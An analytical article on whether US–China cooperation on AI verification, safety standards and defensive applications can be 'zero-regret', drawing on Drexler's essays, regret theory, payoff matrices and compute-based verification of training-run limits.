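# Zero-regret cooperative steps in AI between rival powers: verification, safety standards and defensive applications

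## Rival powers, AI and the proposal for zero-regret steps

A zero-regret cooperative step is something two rival states do together that leaves each no worse off than if it had stayed out, whatever the other side does and however the technology turns out. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, applied the phrase to artificial intelligence in a 2025 essay and named three kinds of work that he thought qualified: verification protocols (ways of checking that a party keeps its commitments), safety standards and defensive applications. An ordinary arms control treaty requires a state to give something up and then to trust, or check, that its rival has done the same. A step that leaves a state no worse off even when its rival cheats would require no trust, so governments that agree on very little could still take it.

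Whether any real measure is zero-regret depends partly on who the rivals are and what each could lose. In AI, the most important rivals are the United States and China.

### The United States and China at the end of 2026

American companies have the most capable public models, and Chinese companies follow by some months, though the number depends on the test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took models that anyone can download and looked up when a closed model on public sale had first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. This compares open models with closed ones, but it also serves as a national comparison because the open leader is Chinese and the closed leader is American. In May CAISI, the US government's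 centre for testing AI models, put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind on nine benchmarks that ranged from mathematics to cybersecurity. The gap looked larger in hacking. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American study, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. These figures cover different models in different months, so they do not show a trend. They also exclude laboratories' private models, and Raschka notes that some laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with those.

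Washington tries to keep its lead by restricting China's access to the advanced chips on which companies train and run their models. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai call the current policy "selective, conditional approval", a compromise between keeping the Chinese market and denying China a stable supply of computing power. Observers disagree about how well the policy works. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the output of another). Two months earlier, Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, wrote that Chinese laboratories were catching up with less computing power by using it more efficiently. US agencies accused six Chinese firms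 of catching up by training on American models, though analysts thought this could not fully explain their progress.

Both governments also say that AI is dangerous, but the dangers they name overlap only in part. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, a leading American voice on the talks with China, has named the risk that non-state actors get hold of advanced models. In November he added the risk of a "misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's president, Xi Jinping, has said that AI must develop under human control, while President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it threatens humanity, according to ChinaTechNews's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). When the two governments agreed in September on an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, both described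 the dialogue's subject only as "risks and benefits", in statements quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Military use is the clearest danger on both lists. Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, by Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

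### The security dilemma and the tools for easing it

Two states in this position can frighten each other without meaning to. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. Suppose American engineers train a model to find flaws in the software that runs American power stations, so that they can fix those flaws. The same model could find flaws in Chinese power stations. Planners in Beijing cannot tell which use the engineers intend, so they prudently assume the worse one and order a model of their own. Planners in Washington then reason the same way about that model.

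A confidence-building measure makes this kind of misreading less likely without limiting anyone's forces. In *How the US and China can step back from the battle*, MacCarthy proposed a very modest one for the AI dialogue. The two sides would begin by telling each other what they know about AI risks and how they assess and reduce them, with no agreement expected at that stage.

Such talks run on two tracks. Track one is negotiation between officials. American and Chinese officials held a track one meeting on AI in Geneva in 2024, but it stalled. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, conclude from this that each government should send senior officials together with technical experts. Track two is dialogue between people who hold no office, such as scientists and former officials. They cannot commit their governments, which is part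 of why they can speak freely. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, published by Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, includes one contributor's report that Chinese and American experts have quietly held such meetings for several years. The participants have discussed loss of control over AI, AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks, and have spent some of the time working out what each side means by its terms.

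### Drexler's argument

Drexler published *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, on 8 May 2025, a year before Washington and Beijing agreed to hold their dialogue. The article's technical examples date from that spring and have aged, but its reasoning does not depend on them.

Drexler begins with what governments cannot know. Experts disagree about what present systems can do. New algorithms keep lowering the computing power needed for a given result, so counting a rival's chips gives a government only a rough idea of what the rival can build. AI already does part of the work of AI research, which speeds up progress and makes its direction harder to predict. Governments also do not know what their rivals know. His example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that came to light in 2023 after years inside critical American infrastructure.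 Nobody can tell whether later advances, in surveillance for instance, will resolve these uncertainties or add new ones.

He concludes from this that no state can be confident of winning an AI race. He thinks even a technical lead seldom translates directly into a military one. Systems that do well under controlled conditions often fail when an adversary tries to break them, and armies have repeatedly misjudged how new weapons would perform, from tanks and machine guns in the First World War to small drones in recent conflicts. A war with AI on both sides might involve weapons and tactics that nobody has seen yet.

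Events since 2025 bear out some of this. Chinese laboratories have got further on limited hardware than a simple count of chips would suggest, and estimates of the public gap still run from three months to eight. But uncertainty about the size of a lead is not the same as uncertainty about who holds it, and each of those estimates puts American companies in front. Bessent treats the matter as settled. In May he told CNBC that the United States could have "wholesome discussions" with China on AI "because we are in the lead", and he doubted that the talks would be happening if China were as far ahead, in remarks that *Bessent: AI talks with China possible because of US lead* (2026) reproduces. That is close to the reverse of Drexler's logic. Drexler expects doubt to push states towards cooperation, whereas Bessent credits confidence. If Bessent is right about his own government's motives, a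 shrinking American lead could end the very talks that Drexler's argument would predict it to encourage. (It is also possible for doubt to make states race harder: a government unsure whether it is ahead has an obvious reason to run faster.)

Drexler's next argument holds even if the doubt ends. He allows that the gap might one day grow so wide that one side could dominate the other, and that both might see this coming. A state that believed it was losing, rightly or wrongly, would see a threat to its existence and might resort to extreme measures, including nuclear ones. In a footnote, Drexler describes a scenario in which the losing state explodes a nuclear weapon at high altitude off its rival's coast. The electromagnetic pulse destroys unprotected electronics, including data centres, for hundreds of kilometres inland, without directly injuring anyone on the ground. The attacker gambles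 that its rival will retaliate in kind and go no further. On this account, the confidence in victory that a racing state most wants is itself dangerous.

This is probably the stronger half of the case, because it still applies if the United States really is ahead and knows it. But Drexler doesn't estimate how likely such an attack would be, and a government that thought it very unlikely could accept the risk and carry on.

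He thinks states can predict the order of future advances with some assurance, though not their dates, because each advance depends on the ones before it. Software that engineers can prove secure should come first. It makes possible what he calls structured transparency, arrangements that let a state verify chosen facts about a rival's systems while the rest stays hidden. Manufacturing then expands greatly, which lets states design and deploy new systems quickly and in quantity. Only after that can they field defensive weapons in overwhelming numbers and prove to each other that the weapons are defensive. If the technology develops this way, states will eventually be able to choose a safer arrangement than an arms race, and they can start preparing for it without giving up the positions they hold now.

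The early cooperative steps are how they would start. Joint work on verification protocols, safety standards and defensive applications, Drexler writes, "creates zero-regret options likely to benefit all parties". He claims four benefits for it:

- It reduces risks that both sides already recognise, and it closes off none of their future options.
- It produces technical knowledge that is useful for competing as well as for cooperating.
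- It develops options for verification infrastructure that would serve the interests of several countries.
- It creates diplomatic and technical channels that the parties could use to coordinate later.

Much of the value of zero-regret steps is option value, meaning that they create choices that would otherwise be unavailable later. For example, negotiators in a hurry can use an inspection method only if engineers have already tested it.

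The claim about knowledge is the awkward one, because if joint work teaches a state things that help it compete, it presumably teaches the rival such things too, and the rival may make better use of them. Drexler does not discuss this in the essay, nor does he set out what a state would lose if its partner joined in bad faith. His wording is also less firm than "zero-regret" suggests. He puts the passage under the heading "Low-Risk Cooperative Steps", and shortly before it he credits his wider strategy with "minimal strategic downsides". A state that feels threatened will want to know how low the risk is.

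### The late pivot

None of this requires rival powers to stop competing. Five months earlier, on 9 December 2024, Drexler had published *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, in which he called it unrealistic to propose reversing current trends. He instead proposed what he later called the "late pivot", in which states keep competing for now, draw up contingency plans for cooperation, and turn to those plans when the risks have become too plain to ignore.

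Drexler argues that such a late turn could succeed because advanced AI would let states design and build things far faster than they can today. A change in military posture that would once have taken decades might take years, or in some scenarios months. The thinking is the slow part, but it can begin now. He wants technical studies of how states could deploy defences and verification quickly, political studies of how governments might come to see their interests differently, and contact with the analysts who shape strategy in rival capitals.

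He also describes how this turn might happen. In his scenario, researchers who study AI-enabled defence look for lessons in US–Soviet arms control, and participants in track two talks find unexpected common ground. Growing uncertainty leads security establishments to reconsider their strategy, and official negotiators adopt ideas from the unofficial talks. Working verification then makes confidence-building steps possible, and military forces shift quickly towards defence. The great powers keep their autonomy, and their remaining disputes no longer threaten anyone's survival.

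The Cold War offers some support for the early part of this account. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi summit in Beijing should make shared AI risks a priority* describes how American and Soviet experts worked together on satellite monitoring, on-site inspection techniques and missile data exchanges while their governments remained adversaries. The article acknowledges that the comparison with AI is incomplete. Software, for example, is easier to copy and hide than a missile.

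Timing is the weak point of the plan. Drexler wants the pivot to come late, but before a crisis, yet he also argues that governments cannot foresee when new capabilities will arrive, even if they know the order. A leader who waits for the danger to become obvious may find that the rival saw it some months earlier and chose to attack or race ahead. Early cooperation is partly insurance against this, because a late pivot takes less time when the channels exist and engineers have already tested the checks. The plan therefore depends heavily on how much states lose by taking the early steps. Even a state bent on winning has no reason to refuse steps that lose it nothing, but if the steps involve some loss, each side has a motive to put them off, and few channels or tested checks may exist when the time comes to pivot.

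By 2026 similar ideas had reached ordinary policy debate, usually in more cautious language. MacCarthy and Schonander, for example, wanted the US–China dialogue to remain an exchange of technical best practice, with export controls and access to American models excluded. After AI company employees called on governments to "pace" frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), the Institute for Progress, a think tank, published *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues. "Low-regret" implies a small loss at worst, rather than none.

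## What makes a cooperative step zero-regret

Decision theorists measure regret with hindsight. A person who leaves an umbrella at home regrets it on a wet day by whatever staying dry would have been worth, and on a fine day not at all. Mayer and Good define the term this way in a comment on whether it is rational to vote: regret is the gap between what an act yields and what the best act would have yielded, had the chooser known the facts beforehand. If u(a, s) is the payoff of action a in state of the world s, then

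$$R(a, s) = \max_{a'} u(a', s) - u(a, s)$$

where a′ ranges over every action that was available. Regret is never negative, and it is zero only if nothing else would have done better.

A cooperative step can be called zero-regret if it never does worse than abstaining: u(step, s) ≥ u(abstain, s) for every state of the world s. Such a step can still carry a good deal of regret, because something bolder might have done better. This definition is more useful than the literal one, which requires the step to be the best choice in every state. Almost nothing meets that standard, because a bold treaty does best if the rival is honest and the danger is great, while staying out does best if the rival cheats and the danger turns out to be slight. Drexler does not seem to mean the literal version, since in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* he claims only that early cooperation would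 probably benefit everyone.

### A worked example

Suppose a government can join its rival in research on verification, stay out, or slow its own AI development in return for a promise it cannot check. It does not know whether the rival is honest or means to exploit the arrangement, or whether the AI risk that both countries face is severe or mild, so there are four possible states of the world. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. Each is a gain or loss compared with staying out, which counts as zero in every state.

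| Payoff | Honest rival, severe risk | Honest rival, mild risk | Exploiting rival, severe risk | Exploiting rival, mild risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint verification research | 9 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Abstaining | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unverified restraint | 20 | −5 | −40 | −30 |

Restraint brings a large benefit if the risk is severe and both sides keep their word. If the risk is mild, the state has given up useful technology for nothing, and if the rival cheats, the state has also fallen behind. The possible gains and losses from research are much smaller. If the risk is severe, the state still gains slightly from research with a rival that exploits it, because the state's engineers learn something about how the other side would try to defeat a check. If the risk is mild, they have little use for that lesson, and the state takes a small loss from wasted time and leaked information.

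Subtracting each payoff from the best one in its column gives the regrets:

| Regret | Honest, severe | Honest, mild | Exploiting, severe | Exploiting, mild | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint verification research | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Abstaining | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Unverified restraint | 0 | 5 | 41 | 30 | 41 |

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 that people who cannot assign probabilities to the states should pick the action whose largest regret is smallest. By that rule, the government should do the research. But the research is a low-regret step rather than a zero-regret one, because in the last state it does worse than abstaining by 1.

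The largest regret of research, 11, comes from the most favorable state in the table, where research beats abstaining by 9 but falls 11 short of restraint. If restraint were not an option, the largest regret would drop to 1, even though the research itself had not changed. Comparing a step with abstaining does not depend on what other options exist, so it is the better test for a government that wants to know whether the step could hurt it.

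Even a loss as small as 1 means the government has to ask how likely that state is. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is severe, whether or not the rival is honest. Then research beats abstaining on average only if the chance of an honest rival is above about 47%. If the chance of severe risk is 30%, a 13% chance of an honest rival is enough, and if it is above 50%, research is better on average even if the rival is certain to cheat. A true zero-regret step would be worth taking whatever these probabilities were, but here two officials could agree on every payoff in the table and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

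A state that abstains from joint research can still do verification research by itself, and the zeros in this comparison stand for whatever it would have achieved that way. This makes the test harder to pass than it first appears, because what engineers learn from a joint project doesn't count in its favor if they could have learned it at home. A rival mostly adds its own trust in the result and methods that work on both countries' equipment, and a rival that intends to cheat adds little of either.

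### How a step can cost something

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes four risks of joint technical work: it may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. The paper says this list is incomplete, and a government deciding whether to take part faces at least two more risks: lost freedom of action and complacency.

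The most familiar risk is that secrets leak. If American and Chinese specialists wanted to estimate how much damage AI-enabled hacking could do to a country's power grid, they would need to know the grid in detail, and the other country's intelligence services would soon know it too. Inspectors who visit a data centre to count its chips may also see how the owners guard it. This is the transparency–security trade-off, in which information that proves compliance may also help an attacker. Although a government can end a joint project at any time, the other side keeps what it has learned.

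Capability spillover happens when safety work also makes AI more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. This made models both better behaved and better at their tasks. A state that wanted to keep such an improvement to itself loses an advantage by sharing it. How much of that loss the joint project causes depends on what would have happened without it. If the state's own laboratories were about to publish the same method, the project shortened its lead by a few months at most.

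Sabotage is rarer but could do far more harm. If the two sides build a verification tool together, the rival's engineers could hide a flaw in it that later lets their government pass inspection while breaking the rules. The loss would come years afterwards, when the other state has signed a treaty and cut back its own programme because it trusted checks that do not work. That would put a number closer to −40 than to −1 in the research row of the table above. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, which makes flaws harder to hide but does not rule them out.

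A government can also lose freedom of action without signing anything. Once talks begin, ministers may hesitate to tighten export controls in case the other side ends the talks, and a rival that notices this can exploit it by threatening to walk out. A technical document that engineers drafted as voluntary advice may also later restrict what a government can require at home, because World Trade Organization rules, as Bucknall and colleagues describe them, oblige members to use international standards in place of domestic ones.

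Complacency is the hardest harm to foresee. Officials who have a working channel to the other side may come to treat it as evidence of good intentions and spend less on checking for themselves. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and colleagues recommend that American intelligence agencies track where foreign competitors have large amounts of computing power, since no technical check on declared data centres can find an undeclared one. Keeping up this work gives a state some protection against trusting its rival too much. A related problem is risk compensation, in which people take more risks because each one has become less dangerous.

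Cooperation also takes people and money. Fist and colleagues report that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on AI verification. A government that assigns ten of them to a project with its rival takes them away from other work, and if the rival wastes their time, that loss alone is enough to produce the −1.

Bucknall and colleagues judge that researching verification and writing shared protocols are less risky for rivals than sharing infrastructure or jointly testing models. Their ranking is a useful guide to where to look, but it is based on risk alone. Without estimates of the benefits, it cannot establish that cooperating in any of the four areas leaves a state at least as well off as staying out.

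### When the rival gains more

The remaining drawback arises even if nobody cheats. A state may refuse a step that would benefit both sides because the other would gain more. Through the late 1980s and early 1990s, political scientists argued about how often this happens, in what they call the relative-gains debate.

Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that the problem should be taken seriously. States have no world government to protect them, he reasoned, so they worry that today's partner will be tomorrow's enemy and watch the gap between their own gains and the partner's. He wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal as U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is the partner's, and k measures how much it minds the gap. A state that gains something itself will therefore accept a deal (U > 0) as long as W is less than V(1 + 1/k). For the gain of 9 that research yields in the best state of the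 table, the limit on the rival's gain is 18 if k is 1, and 11.25 if k is 4, as it might be between bitter enemies.

Concern for relative position matters most in the cells of the table with middling payoffs. With an honest rival and a mild risk, research is worth exactly 0 in absolute terms. If the rival gains even 2 from it in that state, a government that cares about the gap at all is worse off than if it had abstained. So a step that is harmless in absolute terms can fail the zero-regret test once relative position counts.

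Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that this worry is strongest between two states and fades quickly as more join. A state that turns down a good deal to hold back one competitor falls behind all the others that accept it. This argument is good for trade but weaker for frontier AI, where the United States and China are so far ahead of everyone else that they are close to Snidal's two-state case.

Robert Powell, also in 1991, asked why states would care about relative gains. He modelled states that want only their own long-run welfare and found that they still act as if relative gains matter when a partner could use an advantage against them by force. When war is too damaging to be worth considering, the concern disappears. Powell's version seems the most helpful here because it replaces a question about attitudes with one about technology, namely whether the rival can turn its extra gain into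 power over us. A better method of finding software flaws can be turned into power quite directly, while an agreed definition of an AI incident gives a rival very little.

A state may reasonably refuse a step that helps both sides if its rival would gain much more and could turn the difference into military or coercive power. The leader usually has more to teach, so it has more reason to worry than the follower. But sharing knowledge that both sides already have doesn't give the rival such an advantage. Fist and colleagues argue that publishing general technical measurements of AI progress would probably not change the balance between the two countries, because most leading companies in both already understand them well.

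In Powell's account, the harm from a rival's larger gain is a later loss to the state itself, so the payoffs should include it from the start. An analyst who counts only immediate gains will wrongly classify many steps as zero-regret.

### Drexler's payoff matrix

On 22 May 2025, two weeks after his essay on zero-regret options, Drexler assigned payoffs to the larger choice between cooperation and rivalry. In *Coercive Cooperation*, each great power either cooperates, by seeking a stable defence for both, or seeks domination. Each cell gives the state's own payoff first and its rival's second.

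| | Rival cooperates | Rival seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| State cooperates | +95, +95 | −100, +100 |
| State seeks domination | +100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

The question marks are Drexler's. If both sides race, one will probably win and the other lose, but nobody knows which. He ranks mutual cooperation almost as high as outright victory because he expects advanced AI to create so much wealth that a share of it would be nearly as good as the whole.

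These numbers imply how likely victory must be before a state prefers to race, though Drexler does not calculate it. If a state has probability p of winning, racing is worth 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100. That exceeds the 95 from mutual cooperation only if p is greater than 97.5%. This threshold depends on the value given to cooperation. Drexler concedes in a footnote that the small difference between 95 and 100 reflects only material welfare and may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of recovering sacred territory. If mutual cooperation were worth 60, a state would prefer to race if its probability of winning exceeded 80%.

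Drexler's payoff matrix does not quite support his claim that informed and rational states with confidence in each other would choose mutual cooperation. A state that is sure its rival will cooperate gets 95 by cooperating and 100 by seeking domination, so it should seek domination. A state that expects its rival to seek domination gets −100 by cooperating, and any alternative is better. Each side therefore does better by seeking domination whatever the other does, and both end up in a race that neither wanted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone does not solve it, because each side can gain by betraying even a rival it trusts completely.

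A small change in the assumptions would change the result. The +100 payoff depends on a state being certain to win if it turns on a cooperating rival. If the attempt had more than a 2.5% chance of ending in the loser's −100, cooperation would be the better choice. Detection has a similar effect. If a rival that catches the defector early joins the race at even odds, which is worth 0 on average, a 5% chance of discovery is enough to cancel the expected gain from defecting. If mutual cooperation is again valued at 60, the required chance of discovery rises to 40%. So fairly crude checks might be enough if Drexler is right about the wealth to come, but the checks need to be good if he is much too optimistic.

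Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, dispute that the temptation exists in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the race a trust dilemma, in which a state that expects its rival to cooperate does best by cooperating too. In their example, two cooperating states get 10 each and two racing states get 1 each. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. On these numbers, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. They give racing alone a low value because they expect even the winner to suffer. A state close to victory invites attack, it may lose control of what it builds, and whoever commands the system could overthrow the government at home. They don't estimate how likely these outcomes are, and they adopt the assumption, made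 by advocates of racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) of the RAND Corporation modelled the United States and China as players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. He found that they end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding destabilising new weapons or pre-emptive strikes made the outcome worse, and so did letting the players meet repeatedly, which helps them cooperate in many such models. Conditions for cooperation could appear only when he added shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or AI that doesn't behave as its developers intended.

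The three models differ mainly in how much a state fears the consequences of its own success, and there is no good way to measure that. This helps explain why Drexler likes steps that don't require a state to change its strategy. In his matrix, a government that moves to cooperation alone risks a payoff of −100. A government that joins a verification project while continuing to compete risks about the −1 in the earlier table, or rather more if the project is open to sabotage, and it doesn't first have to work out which game it is playing. If the project succeeds, it also makes betrayal easier to detect.

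Drexler thinks beliefs obstruct cooperation more than temptation does. Most strategists, he argues, think mutual cooperation is technically impossible, and no state will accept losing, so racing looks like the only realistic option. His remedy, which gives the essay its title, is coercive cooperation, meaning pressure that moves a rival towards an outcome that would benefit it too. A state that sees the possibility first would publish detailed analysis of how defence and verification could work, use ordinary diplomatic leverage, and find allies among the rival's own analysts. Drexler prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he borrows from the strategist Thomas Schelling. A state that makes a threat promises punishment it might not want to carry out, whereas a state that gives a warning points to something that will follow anyway, such as the danger of an unlimited arms race.

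Drexler thinks that a state that refuses mutual security while understanding that it is feasible would be signalling hostile intent, and that its rival could naturally respond by arming faster. But an outsider cannot easily tell a hostile government from one that doesn't believe the analysis or suspects a trick. And if refusing a step brings on a military build-up, a government may be better off accepting even a step that harms it. So a step is zero-regret only if it leaves a state at least as well off as abstaining would if nobody punished abstention.

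### Low regret for one country

The Institute for Progress, whose "low-regret" recommendations appeared in August 2026, had a narrower problem in mind, which was how to prepare for the automation of AI research without knowing how dangerous it will be. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, propose that any American policy adopted in the meantime should meet five criteria:

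- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It has low costs, or clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely.
- It does not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories and countries.
- It does not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

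The third criterion covers the difference between severe and mild risk in the worked example. It is looser than zero regret, since a measure with substantial drawbacks could still pass if it had clear benefits elsewhere. The fourth criterion would exclude unverified restraint, which leaves a careful country behind a careless one. None of the five criteria addresses what a rival could do with the cooperation itself, such as copying a method or hiding a flaw in a shared tool. That omission is reasonable in a list meant mainly for domestic policy, but a joint step could meet all five criteria and still be a bad idea.

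The recommendations also show that a measure can be low-regret for one country and clearly harmful to another. Seven of the 23 aim to extend the American lead, including tighter controls on chips and on the machines that make them. Under the next one, Washington would use its dialogue with Beijing to draw up joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare verification measures. Fist and colleagues see no conflict, because a longer lead gives the United States more time and leverage. Officials in Beijing might well see one, because the seven measures could convince them that the offer of cooperation comes from an exploiting rival. A cooperative step has to pass the test under each government's own payoffs.

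In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) apply similar thinking to domestic law. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI for now while building the capacity to regulate it competently if the need becomes clear. This preparation has option value, but it costs money. The Institute for Progress, for instance, wants at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the American testing centre. If the risks turn out to be mild, part of that money will have been wasted, which is another reason to expect low regret more often than zero regret.

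### Four questions to ask of a step

Governments will rarely be able to fill in a table like the one above with confidence, but they can find most of the likely losses by asking four questions. The first three are about limiting the size of a loss, and the fourth is about whether there is a loss at all. These questions do not protect against complacency, so a state also has to keep up its own intelligence work.

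- Is the step reversible? A government should be able to withdraw at short notice and without penalty. This works for access and obligations but not for knowledge, which stays with the rival.
- Is it reciprocal? Both sides should contribute and receive at about the same time, in stages small enough that neither is far ahead if the other stops.
- Is it separable from secrets? Under the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, states could use only certified sensors of an agreed resolution. They settled what the other side would be able to see before anyone took off.
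- Is it useful even if the rival cheats? The honest comparison is with what the same people could have achieved at home, and it has to hold when the shared risk turns out to be mild as well as when it is severe.

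## How AI commitments could be checked, and what each check reveals

A government monitoring a rival wants to see enough to catch cheating, while the rival wants to reveal nothing that would help an attacker. An agreement is possible only if some form of monitoring satisfies both. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that such monitoring usually doesn't exist, and that this transparency–security trade-off is the main reason states have signed so few arms control treaties.

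Their model has two states. One can arm in secret, and the other can respond by arming too or by going to war, which is costly for both. Suppose the first state promises not to arm but lets no inspectors in. It keeps its word only if

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda\,(W - V) - k$$

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state's spies and satellites notice an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both states an arms race. W is what the cheating state could expect from a conflict once armed, V is what it would get if the deal collapsed, k is the cost of arming, and δ is the weight it puts on the next period. The left side is the reward the cheating state puts at risk, multiplied by the chance of exposure. The right side is the gain from cheating.

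Admitting inspectors raises τ, which makes cheating less attractive. But inspectors may also learn where the inspected state's defences are weak. That makes war more attractive to the government that sent them, which could then break the deal itself.

In the model, successful arming always becomes known immediately, which is why λ also appears on the left side. This assumption fits bombers better than an AI system, which a state could use secretly for months. If success can stay secret, deterrence depends on τ alone, and monitoring has to be better than the formula implies.

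Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off at work in three different periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because, they conclude, it feared the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because they would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful arms limits of those years covered only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

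Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 technologies to find which make the trade-off worst. They looked at two problems. A weapon can look like its civilian counterpart, so inspectors have to look closely to tell them apart. The technology can also be used throughout the economy and the military, so a close look reveals a great deal else. Nuclear technology has only the first problem. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but an inspector there learns little about tanks or aircraft, and states have accepted very thorough inspections. Drones, cyber weapons and modern space systems have both problems. They call this combination the "dead zone", because agreements on almost every technology in it have failed. They expect AI to belong there too, and suggest that states make rules about behaviour, whose effects they can observe,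 instead of about capabilities.

That conclusion is about telling military AI from civilian AI. A limit on the computing used in a training run doesn't require that distinction, since it applies whatever the model is for. The second problem remains, because one data centre may serve chatbot users, intelligence analysts and weapons designers. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large computing clusters somewhere between missile silos and biology laboratories. They are fairly easy to watch because they are big industrial sites that need power, cooling and specialised chips. But an inspector who measured their use could learn how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which buildings are used for national-security work.

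The engineering task is to achieve the structured transparency Drexler hopes for. Amodo, a hardware firm that builds verification equipment, describes this in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* as agreeing on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check, while model weights, training data and customer data stay hidden.

### From a goal to a checkable claim

To make sure that neither trains a dangerously powerful model without warning, Washington and Beijing would need a proxy for danger, which cannot be measured directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the amount of computing in training, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a treaty about it directly. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis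 and colleagues (2025) propose prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring those above 10²². The upper limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many operations to train.

A checkable claim also needs a place and a period, as in "no training run above 10²⁴ operations took place in this data centre during the past year". An Nvidia H100, an older type of chip, can sustain roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a large run, so a run at the limit takes about 29,000 chip-days. In a data centre with 100,000 of these chips, that run would take about a month on 1,000 of them or about seven hours on all of them.

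A claim about how much computing a training run used is useful only to the extent that computing indicates what the model can do. Engineers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing, so a run of 10²⁴ operations that is harmless today may not be in three years. Daley points out that a model can also gain abilities after training if its owner lets it compute for longer on each question. The parties to a treaty would have to revise the threshold regularly.

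Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four parts. The verifier needs to know that the runs an operator declares took place as described, that they complied with the rules, that they account for everything the known data centres did, and that no unknown data centres exist. A method that works well for one of these parts may not help with the others.

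*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published in late November by Chinese and Western researchers, sorts the methods into three families. Broadly, people do the checking in oversight-based verification, computers produce evidence about their own work in proof-based verification, and equipment installed around the computers supplies the evidence in infrastructure-based verification. The families overlap, and the more ambitious designs use all three.

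### Oversight: declarations and inspections

In the oldest method, the operator declares what it has and what it did, and inspectors visit to check. For the example claim, the operator would list its chips, their serial numbers, the building's power supply, and the size and dates of every training run. Inspectors would count the chips, compare the count with purchase records, and interview staff.

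Counting chips can rule out a run of 10²⁴ operations only at very small sites. Fewer than about 80 H100s could not reach that total in a year, even if they ran without a break. The example data centre could do more than a thousand such runs in that time, so its chip count cannot show whether it did one. Someone standing beside a running computer also learns almost nothing about its calculations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

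Oversight of computing therefore depends heavily on people who know what happened. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work, and judge all three relatively ready for use because states have long experience with them. How well these methods work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. They might never reveal a training run staffed by a few dozen trusted engineers in a country that punishes leaks severely.

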